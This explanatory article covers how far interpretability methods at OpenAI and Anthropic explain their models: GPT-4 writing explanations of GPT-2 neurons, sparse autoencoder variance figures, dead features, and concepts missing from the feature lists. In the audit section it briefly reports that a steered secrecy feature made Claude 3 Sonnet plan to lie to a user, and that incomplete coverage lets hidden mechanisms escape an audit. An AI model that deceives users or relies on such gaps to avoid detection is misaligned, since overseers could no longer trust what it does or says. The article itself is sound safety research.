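# What frontier AI labs say their interpretability methods leave unexplained

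## What does it mean for an interpretability method to cover a model?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal activity. This matters in practice for large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude because outputs alone may not reveal whether a model relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users, as OpenAI noted in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The most ambitious research aims for a complete account of the computation, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

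Nobody has a complete account of what a frontier model does. OpenAI and Anthropic have methods that explain some of it, and both have published figures for how much their methods miss. These figures are hard to interpret or compare because they are fractions of different things. A method's coverage can mean the share it explains of a model's parts, of its activity, of its behaviour or of the prompts given to it.

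### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token using a stack of layers. At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the earlier layers' outputs.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. MLP layers work on one position at a time, using thousands of small computing units called neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function and writes the result back. One common function, ReLU, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An activation is the number, or list of numbers,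 that a part of the network produces on a given input.

Many neurons respond to more than one concept. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they seem to be the norm in language models. If every neuron responded to only one concept, covering a model would be long but straightforward work, because researchers could record what each neuron responds to.

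The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This is possible because, although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to understand fully. They trained a network to store five properties of its input, of differing importance, in two dimensions. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other,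 because activating one looks like faintly activating its neighbours. Rare concepts interfere less often, which is why the network stored more properties when each was usually absent.

It is less clear how far this carries over to large models than the idea's popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Two years later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) still described superposition as a useful theory that had not been tested much. Bereska and Gavves list rival explanations of polysemantic neurons, including that noise during training pushes a network to store the same concept in several places.

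If superposition is even roughly right, the right unit to describe is a direction in the space of activations rather than a neuron. Each concept would have its own direction, and there would be far more directions than neurons. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to find candidate directions. Each unit it learns, called a feature, is active on few inputs and often matches a concept people can name. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that features are much more interpretable than neurons, even after a filter keeps only each neuron's strongest activations.

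### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It converts an activation from the model under study into a long list of feature values, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation of the original activation from that list. Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time, and their formulas are typical.

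Let $x$ be an activation, a list of $D$ numbers. The encoder computes the strength of each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i \cdot x + b_i\right)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned list of weights and $b_i$ a learned offset. The ReLU keeps a feature at exactly zero unless the activation points far enough in the direction that the encoder is looking for. The decoder then adds up the active features, each multiplied by its own learned direction $d_i$, and a constant $b_0$:

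$$\hat{x} = b_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error. The number of features $F$ is much larger than $D$. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, $F$ was about 34 million, and an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token.

Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

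$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises every active feature in proportion to its strength. Without that penalty, nothing would push the SAE towards meaningful features. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) points out that an encoder with more outputs than inputs could simply memorise the activation. The factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$ prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and enlarging every $d_i$ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) used a loss with these two parts, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still does.

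The two terms conflict, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When $\lambda$ is higher, fewer features fire, which makes each activation easier to read but the reconstruction worse. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no principled way to choose the balance, because they wanted interpretability and the loss is only a proxy for it. Training also doesn't name the features, so a person or another model has to label each one afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

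The standard measure of what the reconstruction misses is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. The denominator is the error one would make by ignoring the input and guessing the average every time. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means that the SAE does no better than that constant guess. Many papers quote the complement, variance explained, which is the $R^2$ of ordinary statistics; *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) accordingly writes its FVU as $1 - R^2$.

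### Four measures of coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of a model's neurons or features that have a good description. The model's architecture fixes the total number of neurons, and OpenAI's GPT-2 study covered all 307,200 of them, grading each description by how well a second model could use it to predict the neuron's activations. For features, the total includes only those the SAE learned, so a concept for which it learned no feature does not lower the score.

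Variance explained measures how much of the variation in a model's activations a method reconstructs. Because it requires no human judgement, it is easy to compute and repeat, but it also doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct an activation very well from features that nobody can interpret.

To measure behaviour, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the running model and check how much worse its predictions become. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses a common form of this test, which compares the model's prediction loss before and after the swap and scales the result so that values near 1 mean little damage. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues went further and replaced all of a model's MLP layers at once with learned features, then counted how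 often the most likely next token stayed the same. They also warned that a replacement may reach the same output by different steps.

The last measure is the share of prompts on which an analyst learns something about how the model reached its answer. It is the closest to what people want from interpretability, but also the hardest to standardise, because the analyst decides what counts as learning something.

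An invented example shows how far the four can differ. Suppose a layer's activation is two numbers. The first is +10 if the request is in English and −10 if it is in French. The second is +1 if the request is harmless and −1 if not. All four combinations are equally common. Later layers use only the second number, and the model answers the request if that number is above zero and refuses otherwise. Suppose an SAE with room for only two features learns one for English and one for French. It reconstructs the first number exactly and replaces the second with its average, zero.

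Both features have perfect descriptions, so coverage of parts is 100%. The total variance is 100 + 1 = 101 and the SAE misses 1 of it, so the FVU is 1/101 and coverage of activity is 99%. When the reconstruction replaces the original, however, the second number is always zero and the model refuses every request. Its decisions then match the original model's only on the harmful requests, which make up 50% of the total. An analyst who wants to know why the model refused a request sees only "English" or "French", which doesn't explain the refusal on any prompt. A different SAE that captured only the second number would explain 1% of the variance but preserve every decision.

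A similar case occurs in a real model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates the variance along the single direction in which activations vary most from the remaining variance, which it calls content. SAEs trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33.0% of the content variance unexplained. The dominant direction accounts for so much of the total that reconstructing it almost exactly hides the SAEs' failure to explain a third of the rest.

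There is also direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations well but recover features poorly, or the reverse. This is hard to check on a real language model because, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes, nobody knows the model's true features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic activations built from a known list of features. Of the SAE designs it compares, "matching pursuit" explained the most variance but did poorly at recovering the true features, while "Matryoshka" recovered them best but reconstructed poorly. Matryoshka shows the same pattern on real language models in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests that scores reconstruction and concept detection separately for this reason. So a lab that improves its variance explained has not necessarily found more of what the model represents, and may have found less.

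### Why coverage matters to an audit

An alignment audit is an investigation of whether a model has hidden goals or other undesirable tendencies. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that Anthropic carried out on Claude Opus 4 before deployment, which looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hidden goals, among other things. Auditors can also use tools that don't look inside the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs alongside ordinary conversation and various prompting techniques. If an SAE misses something, it contributes less to the audit, but another tool may still find what it missed.

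Coverage matters little to an auditor who finds something, because researchers can learn about the model from that finding however many other features remain undiscovered. For example, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for secrecy in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they forced it to five times its maximum strength, the model planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user.

A clean audit result depends on coverage. Anthropic lists the question "Did our audit catch everything?" as one of the two main challenges of auditing. Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2022 that answering it would require a way to enumerate all of a model's features, so that one could claim that a certain kind of mechanism does not exist anywhere in the network. Without a complete list, a mechanism that doesn't appear among the features found may still exist in the model. In the two-number example, an auditor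 could inspect and fully understand every feature of the first SAE and still find no trace of the variable that determines whether the model refuses.

Even a correctly labelled feature may not fire every time its concept is present. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) distinguish specificity, the likelihood that a concept is present when its feature fires, from sensitivity, the likelihood that the feature fires when the concept is present. Specificity is easier to check, because it only requires reading the texts on which the feature fires, but an auditor who takes an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent is relying on sensitivity.

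The labs published their main concessions over about two years, starting with OpenAI. On 9 May 2023, alongside the full neuron study by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), OpenAI wrote that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons scored poorly. On 21 May 2024, Anthropic's Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and judged it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Chris Olah, a co-author, added in the July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that features too rare to find might be the vast majority. On 27 March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported that their best replacement for the MLP layers of an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, and that their method did not explain why attention moves information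 where it does. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic said that the method's diagrams, called attribution graphs, had given satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried.

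## How well did GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2?

OpenAI's 2023 study tried to explain GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, neuron by neuron. Until then, researchers had usually worked out what a neuron does by looking at the text that activates it, one neuron at a time, which is impractical for 307,200 neurons. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, write a short explanation of every neuron and then grade the explanations.

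### From explanation to score

OpenAI first ran text through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the text consisted of 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the highest activations, as a list of tokens with a number beside each, and described what they had in common. One description was "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai".

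Next came the simulation. GPT-4 received only the description and some new text, and predicted how strongly the neuron would fire on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation score is the correlation between these simulated activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(s_t-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}}$$

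A score of 1 means the simulated and true activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. Scale doesn't affect the score, so a simulator that always predicts half the true activation still scores 1.

Consider an invented neuron that fires on the names of cities and also on words about cooking. On the five tokens of "In Paris she cooked today", its activations are 0, 8, 0, 8, 0. Suppose GPT-4 noticed only the cities. A simulator working from "names of cities" would predict 0, 10, 0, 0, 0. The two averages are 3.2 and 2, and the formula gives

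$$\rho = \frac{48}{\sqrt{76.8}\,\sqrt{80}} \approx 0.61$$

The explanation misses half of what the neuron does and still scores 0.61, about four times the average for real neurons in the study.

For a neuron that is either on or off, and seldom on, the correlation is close to $\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}$, where precision is the share of predicted firings that really happen and recall is the share of real firings that the explanation predicts. An explanation with perfect precision but only 64% recall would therefore score about 0.8, the level at which OpenAI called a neuron well explained.

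The choice of text also affects the score. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain hardly any activation to predict. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix random excerpts with ones on which the neuron fires most strongly. This mix can raise the scores of polysemantic neurons. If the invented neuron fired slightly less on cooking words than on city names, the top excerpts might all be about cities. If the few random excerpts didn't mention cooking either, "names of cities" would score close to 1. OpenAI accepted this because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and it thought it worth knowing how well the method would work if someone solved that problem.

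Neither kind of correlation depends on whether the neuron matters to the model's output. OpenAI's gold standard for that was ablation scoring, which puts the simulated activations into the running model in place of the real ones:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}{\mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\right]}$$

Here $m(x)$ denotes the model's predicted probabilities for the next token at each position of text $x$, and $m(x, n=s(x))$ denotes those probabilities when simulated values replace the activations of neuron $n$. In the denominator, the neuron is fixed at its average activation $\mu$. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over positions. The score is 1 if the simulated values leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they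 do no better than the constant $\mu$.

Ablation scoring took too much compute to use on every neuron, so OpenAI mostly relied on correlation, which it had found to be a reasonable proxy. The team also checked that people preferred higher-scoring explanations, because an explanation might in principle help a simulator in ways no human could follow.

### What OpenAI found

OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, whose explanations scored at least 0.8. It described most of these neurons as not very interesting, and said there were many interesting neurons that GPT-4 didn't understand. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted 1,700 neurons with such scores, or about 0.6%.

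OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of GPT-4's explanations scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research lab Transluce. Lee and colleagues reran OpenAI's method on ten random neurons from each layer and got a similar average of 0.12, using GPT-4 to write the explanations and the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate the neurons.

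Scores fell with depth, and the thousand best-explained neurons were mostly in the early layers. One likely reason is that early layers contain more units that respond to particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text, and such units are easy to describe. The non-profit research group EleutherAI later observed this pattern in SAE features from GPT-2. Scores also fell steeply as the explained model got bigger, although OpenAI wanted to use the method on its largest models. OpenAI suggested that this drop might also be because later layers are harder to explain.

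GPT-4's explanations scored worse than those of human contractors, but the contractors also scored poorly. Revising GPT-4's explanations raised their scores somewhat. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that explanations tended to be too broad, so they asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples, ran those through GPT-2 and had GPT-4 rewrite the explanation to fit the resulting activations. Scores also rose when OpenAI trained models with different activation functions, which are the nonlinear steps inside neurons.

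The published activations contain a small error. In August 2023, OpenAI added a note to its code repository (reproduced by Ecosyste.ms) saying it had run the GPT-2 models with a slightly different activation function from the original. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this shifted the median activation by 0.009 and one activation in a thousand by more than 0.17. OpenAI said the models behaved very similarly with either function.

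### The limitations OpenAI listed

OpenAI named four limitations of the method. The first is that a short description in ordinary language may be unable to capture a neuron that represents many concepts or a single concept that people have no word for.

The explanations also describe only the text that activates a neuron, not what the neuron does next. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might be preparing the model to capitalize the next word or adding one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would get the same high score in both cases.

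The method also doesn't explain what makes the neuron fire. Even a high-scoring explanation therefore describes only a correlation, and it could do very badly on text unlike the text it came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the paper's warning that this "could cause our understanding to generalize incorrectly". An auditor would most want the explanation to hold on unfamiliar text, and OpenAI hoped such methods would eventually reveal behaviours like dishonesty.

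The remaining limitation, computing cost, is the only one that has largely gone away. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model and cheaper tests, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Were the best explanations right?

Huang and colleagues tested explanations that OpenAI's scoring had rated as successes. They randomly sampled 300 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

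For each explanation, GPT-3.5 produced 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron fired. To find activations the explanation missed, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron fired, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

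The neurons fired on only 64% of the cases that the explanations predicted (precision), and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons fired (recall). The harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, averaged 0.56. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Explanations paired with neurons at random had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's explanations did capture something about their neurons. But within this top group, explanations with higher scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

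How can an explanation score 0.8 and be wrong this often? Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what it predicts is false. OpenAI's scoring used five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. The top excerpts all contain "2000", so the mistake can show only if a random excerpt happens to mention 2001. If a fraction $q$ of all excerpts do, the chance of that is

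$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

With one excerpt in a thousand, it is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the bad explanation can get a perfect score.

OpenAI has a partial defence, because it had claimed only that explanations scoring 0.8 account for most of a neuron's *top-activating* behaviour, whereas Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Some of the missed cases may be weak activations that the explanations were never meant to cover. This can't explain the low precision, though, since a neuron for days of the week should fire on "Thursday".

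Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons influence what the model does. They used tasks that depend on a concept and that GPT-2 XL gets right, such as converting units, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. They illustrate the method with the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons represent the year, giving them the values they had on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. The share of such swaps that produce the expected answer measures the neurons' causal effect.

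The researchers chose which neurons to swap in three ways: by GPT-4's explanations, at random, and by directly measuring how closely each neuron's activations tracked the concept. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as the random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than the random ones, but still far less than the neurons chosen by direct measurement. So the layers contained neurons with more influence over these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations helped little in finding them. Changing a single neuron did not alter the answer in the expected way on any task.

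This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that correlation is a reasonable proxy for causal effect, because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI's ablation score is relative to the effect of fixing the neuron at its average, so a good simulation of the neuron scores close to 1 even when that effect is tiny. Huang and colleagues measured whether each neuron controls the behaviour its explanation suggests, so a neuron can pass OpenAI's test and fail theirs.

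### The explainer, the scoring or the neurons?

Lee and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to GPT-4 missing what neurons do and partly to some neurons having no simple role. The scoring may also be at fault.

The low scores were mostly not due to GPT-4. Scores rose only slowly as OpenAI used stronger models to write the explanations, and even the human contractors did badly. Lee and colleagues presented the excerpts as ordinary text with the most active tokens listed underneath. This raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 but left GPT-4's at about 0.12.

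Choi and colleagues improved the explainer much further. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, for under five cents per neuron. A GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task wrote 25 candidate descriptions of each neuron, and they kept the one with the highest simulation score. They also described each neuron's most positive and most negative activations separately, which can separate some mixed meanings. For example, one neuron's most negative activations were on text about the Pacific Northwest, and some of its most positive were on the words "east coast".

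On a sample of 100 neurons, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.61 on average. A human expert, who could revise each description to improve its score, averaged 0.55. Neurons that were hard for GPT-4 to describe also tended to be hard for the expert, which suggests that some of the difficulty lies in the neurons themselves.

The fourfold difference between the 2023 and 2024 scores doesn't measure how much neuron descriptions improved, because Choi and colleagues studied a different model and scored mostly on top-activating text, with 20 such excerpts for every 5 random ones. They had also fine-tuned their simulator on descriptions like the ones it was used to grade. When they used an ordinary Llama model instead, the average score for the same descriptions fell from 0.61 to 0.38, and the average for human-written descriptions fell to 0.34.

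An explanation's score therefore depends partly on how good the simulator is. OpenAI's simulators improved with size but never matched people at predicting activations from a description, so some good explanations probably scored too low. Human ratings can also mislead. Five of Lee's co-authors looked at the activations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, then rated GPT-4's explanations of them. Explanations from OpenAI's original prompt received an average of 4.4 out of 5, but neurons selected in the same way averaged only 0.23 when the team simulated them again. An explanation can therefore seem to fit the text it was based on and still predict activations poorly on other text.

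Recent work casts further doubt on the scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that most of the variation in scores comes from choices about how to set up the procedure. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) identifies patterns in the evaluation data that let a scoring model perform its task without using the explanation. Its control is a scorer trained with the explanation left blank, and an explanation should get credit only for improving on that scorer's performance.

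The explanations are also often vague. Huang and colleagues point out that more than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to". For example, "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza, so both a simulator and a human reader have to guess which.

The best evidence against neurons as units comes from an experiment in which OpenAI applied the same explainer and scoring to directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. The team started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain and simulate it, and then adjusted the weights to bring the direction's real activations closer to the simulated ones. Atkinson and Feucht report that repeating these steps in layer 10 produced directions with an average top-and-random score of 0.718. The layer's neurons averaged 0.147, and the typical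 direction scored higher than about 98.5% of them.

This shows that GPT-4 could explain some directions inside GPT-2 quite well, most of which weren't neurons. It doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those directions. The search adjusted each direction until it fitted a description, so the high scores are partly a result of the search itself. We also can't tell from a few well-explained directions how much of the layer remains unexplained.

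Huang and colleagues found further signs that concepts are spread over many neurons. When they trained a simple classifier on the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations, the F1 score rose to 0.73. But a classifier trained on 16 random neurons scored 0.69. If almost any 16 neurons carry nearly as much information about a concept as the ones that supposedly represent it, labelling individual neurons is unlikely to work well.

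Scores near 0.15 are therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-4 explained neurons, and somewhat better evidence that most neurons have no short, accurate description. The high scores are a more serious problem for anyone relying on the method, because a high score was supposed to mean that researchers understood the neuron.

### What changed in later work

Most researchers moved from explaining neurons to explaining features, a growing shift described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). OpenAI itself later trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4. Choi and colleagues argued instead that neuron descriptions were already good enough to be useful, without the cost of training an SAE. Their tool helped users find unwanted associations behind known failures of the Llama model. They also found Bible-related neurons that fired on unrelated text, and suggested that if superposition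 causes such misfires, examining neurons could help explain the model's mistakes. *NeuronScope* (2026) also focuses on neurons, using several cooperating AI agents to explain polysemantic ones, but it still scores the explanations with OpenAI's correlation measure.

Later scoring methods took less compute and were somewhat more varied. EleutherAI replaced token-by-token simulation with simpler questions. In "detection", a model reads the explanation and picks out which excerpts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", it checks whether the correct tokens in an excerpt are highlighted. EleutherAI designed these tests partly because simulation can score broad explanations too highly. For a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" can get a high correlation if the test text contains few other uses of the word. The new tests share this weakness when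 their counterexamples are random. EleutherAI also asked a model to use each explanation to write new sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of explanations, none of the sentences did.

Using a wider range of text also helps. EleutherAI found that explanations written from only the strongest activations were too narrow, and that explanations written from examples across the whole range were more accurate on weaker ones. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) similarly criticizes human evaluation for typically covering only the highest-activating inputs, and proposes a way to choose the most informative inputs to show raters.

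OpenAI admitted that its explanations ignored the effects neurons have, and later work has made progress on this too. EleutherAI found a feature that fired on a seemingly random set of function words and punctuation marks. No description of the input explained it, but the tokens it promoted were "her", "she" and "herself". *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that descriptions improve when they draw on both the text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes. *ADAG* (2026) also has a model describe both what activates a neuron and what the neuron affects. For features that other tests miss, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes a score based on intervening in the model.

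Moving from neurons to features has a cost that explanation scores don't show. *DUNE* (2026) compares the two at one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google, using two of Google's SAEs:

| Unit explained | Automated interpretability score | Simulation score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 63.4 | 2.0 | 100% |
| Features, medium SAE | 76.3 | 5.7 | 85.2% |
| Features, small SAE | 80.2 | 6.8 | 80.6% |

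The neurons together make up the layer's entire activity but are the hardest to describe, while the small SAE's features are the easiest and leave out almost a fifth of the variance.

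## How much of a model's activity do sparse autoencoders fail to reproduce?

The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are easier to describe than neurons, but together they reproduce only part of a model's activity. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance. On 6 June, OpenAI reported that when GPT-4 ran on its SAE's output, it performed like a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's result is not necessarily worse, because the two labs measured different things.

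### Anthropic's three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Anthropic gave the same bounds for all three: fewer than 300 features active on an average token, and at least 65% of the variance explained. We therefore can't tell from these bounds how much the extra features in the largest SAE helped.

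The team chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute. They used only the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there.

Many of the features never fired. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
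| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features. Anthropic expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features. The count also slightly overstates how many features are dead in large dictionaries, since a feature for a concept that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in a sample of 10 million.

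### The London boroughs test

Variance explained doesn't show which concepts are missing from a sparse autoencoder's features. To find out, Templeton and colleagues started from things the model demonstrably knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of individual streets in many of them, so they checked whether each borough had its own feature.

The team gave the model a phrase naming the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each feature fires on, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The standard was fairly strict. A feature explained as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" didn't count as a Feynman feature, while one explained as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

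Even in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Some of the other 40% may have had features that Sonnet explained badly, but Anthropic took the result as evidence that the model contains many more features than the SAEs found.

A sparse autoencoder can capture information about a concept without having a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The reconstruction could then be accurate, and the variance explained high, without a feature for the city. But to find the concept, an auditor would have to notice that two unremarkable features mean something specific when they fire together.

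### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training data. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had features, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The counts were rough, because a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

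The same rule fitted all three dictionaries. If $N$ is the number of live features, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N}\ \text{per token}$$

The largest dictionary is likely to have a feature for a concept only if the concept appears at least about once in every 12 million tokens. Finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would probably take about a billion live features.

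It isn't clear whether the SAEs' training data or Claude's matters here, because the two were very similar mixtures of text and the same concepts were rare in both. If the SAEs' data matters, researchers could look for a rare concept by training an SAE on text that mentions it more often. That might not help if Claude's data matters instead.

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide a concept that a smaller one already covers. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each more specific than the original. Other features were new, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest.

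### The limitations Anthropic listed

Anthropic trained the SAEs only on text, without images or the chat-formatted dialogue used to fine-tune Claude. It called this a superficial limitation and found it encouraging that the features still fired on relevant images.

The other limitations were harder to fix. Templeton and colleagues had no direct measure of interpretability to train on, and they had trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present.

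A model may also spread one feature over several layers, which Anthropic calls cross-layer superposition. Little in training pushes a model to keep a feature in a single layer. Applying SAEs to the residual stream partly avoids this problem, because the stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. But if later layers also contribute to a feature, an SAE in the middle of the model can only capture part of it.

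The sparsity penalty also makes SAEs underestimate the features they do find, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with true strength $a$, whose direction has length 1. The SAE chooses a strength $f$ to minimise

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the reconstruction is too weak by $\lambda/2$ even though the SAE has found exactly the right feature. Anthropic believed that shrinkage significantly harmed performance regardless of how many features an SAE had learned. Some of the missing 35% may therefore belong to features that are already in the dictionary.

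Even a complete list of features would not explain the model. Anthropic expected attention layers to have their own form of superposition, and worried that interference in the weights would make it hard to see how features work together. There would also be too many features and circuits for people to study one by one, although automated explanations might help. The theory itself might need changing, because the team thought it quite plausible that some features occupy several dimensions instead of a single direction.

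Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, but they had no estimate of the total and no way to know when they had found them all. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their current methods would take much more compute than training the model had, and they said this "won't be tenable".

The frequency rule helps explain why the compute needed to train an SAE rises so quickly. That compute is proportional to the number of features, $N$, multiplied by the amount of training data. If an SAE must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the data must also grow in proportion to $N$, so the total compute grows as $N^2$. Going from 12 million live features to a billion is an 83-fold increase, so it would take roughly 7,000 times the compute for one layer alone. Anthropic hoped to avoid this by reducing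 the compute needed to run SAEs or by finding ways to learn rare features from less data.

### Running GPT-4 on reconstructed activations

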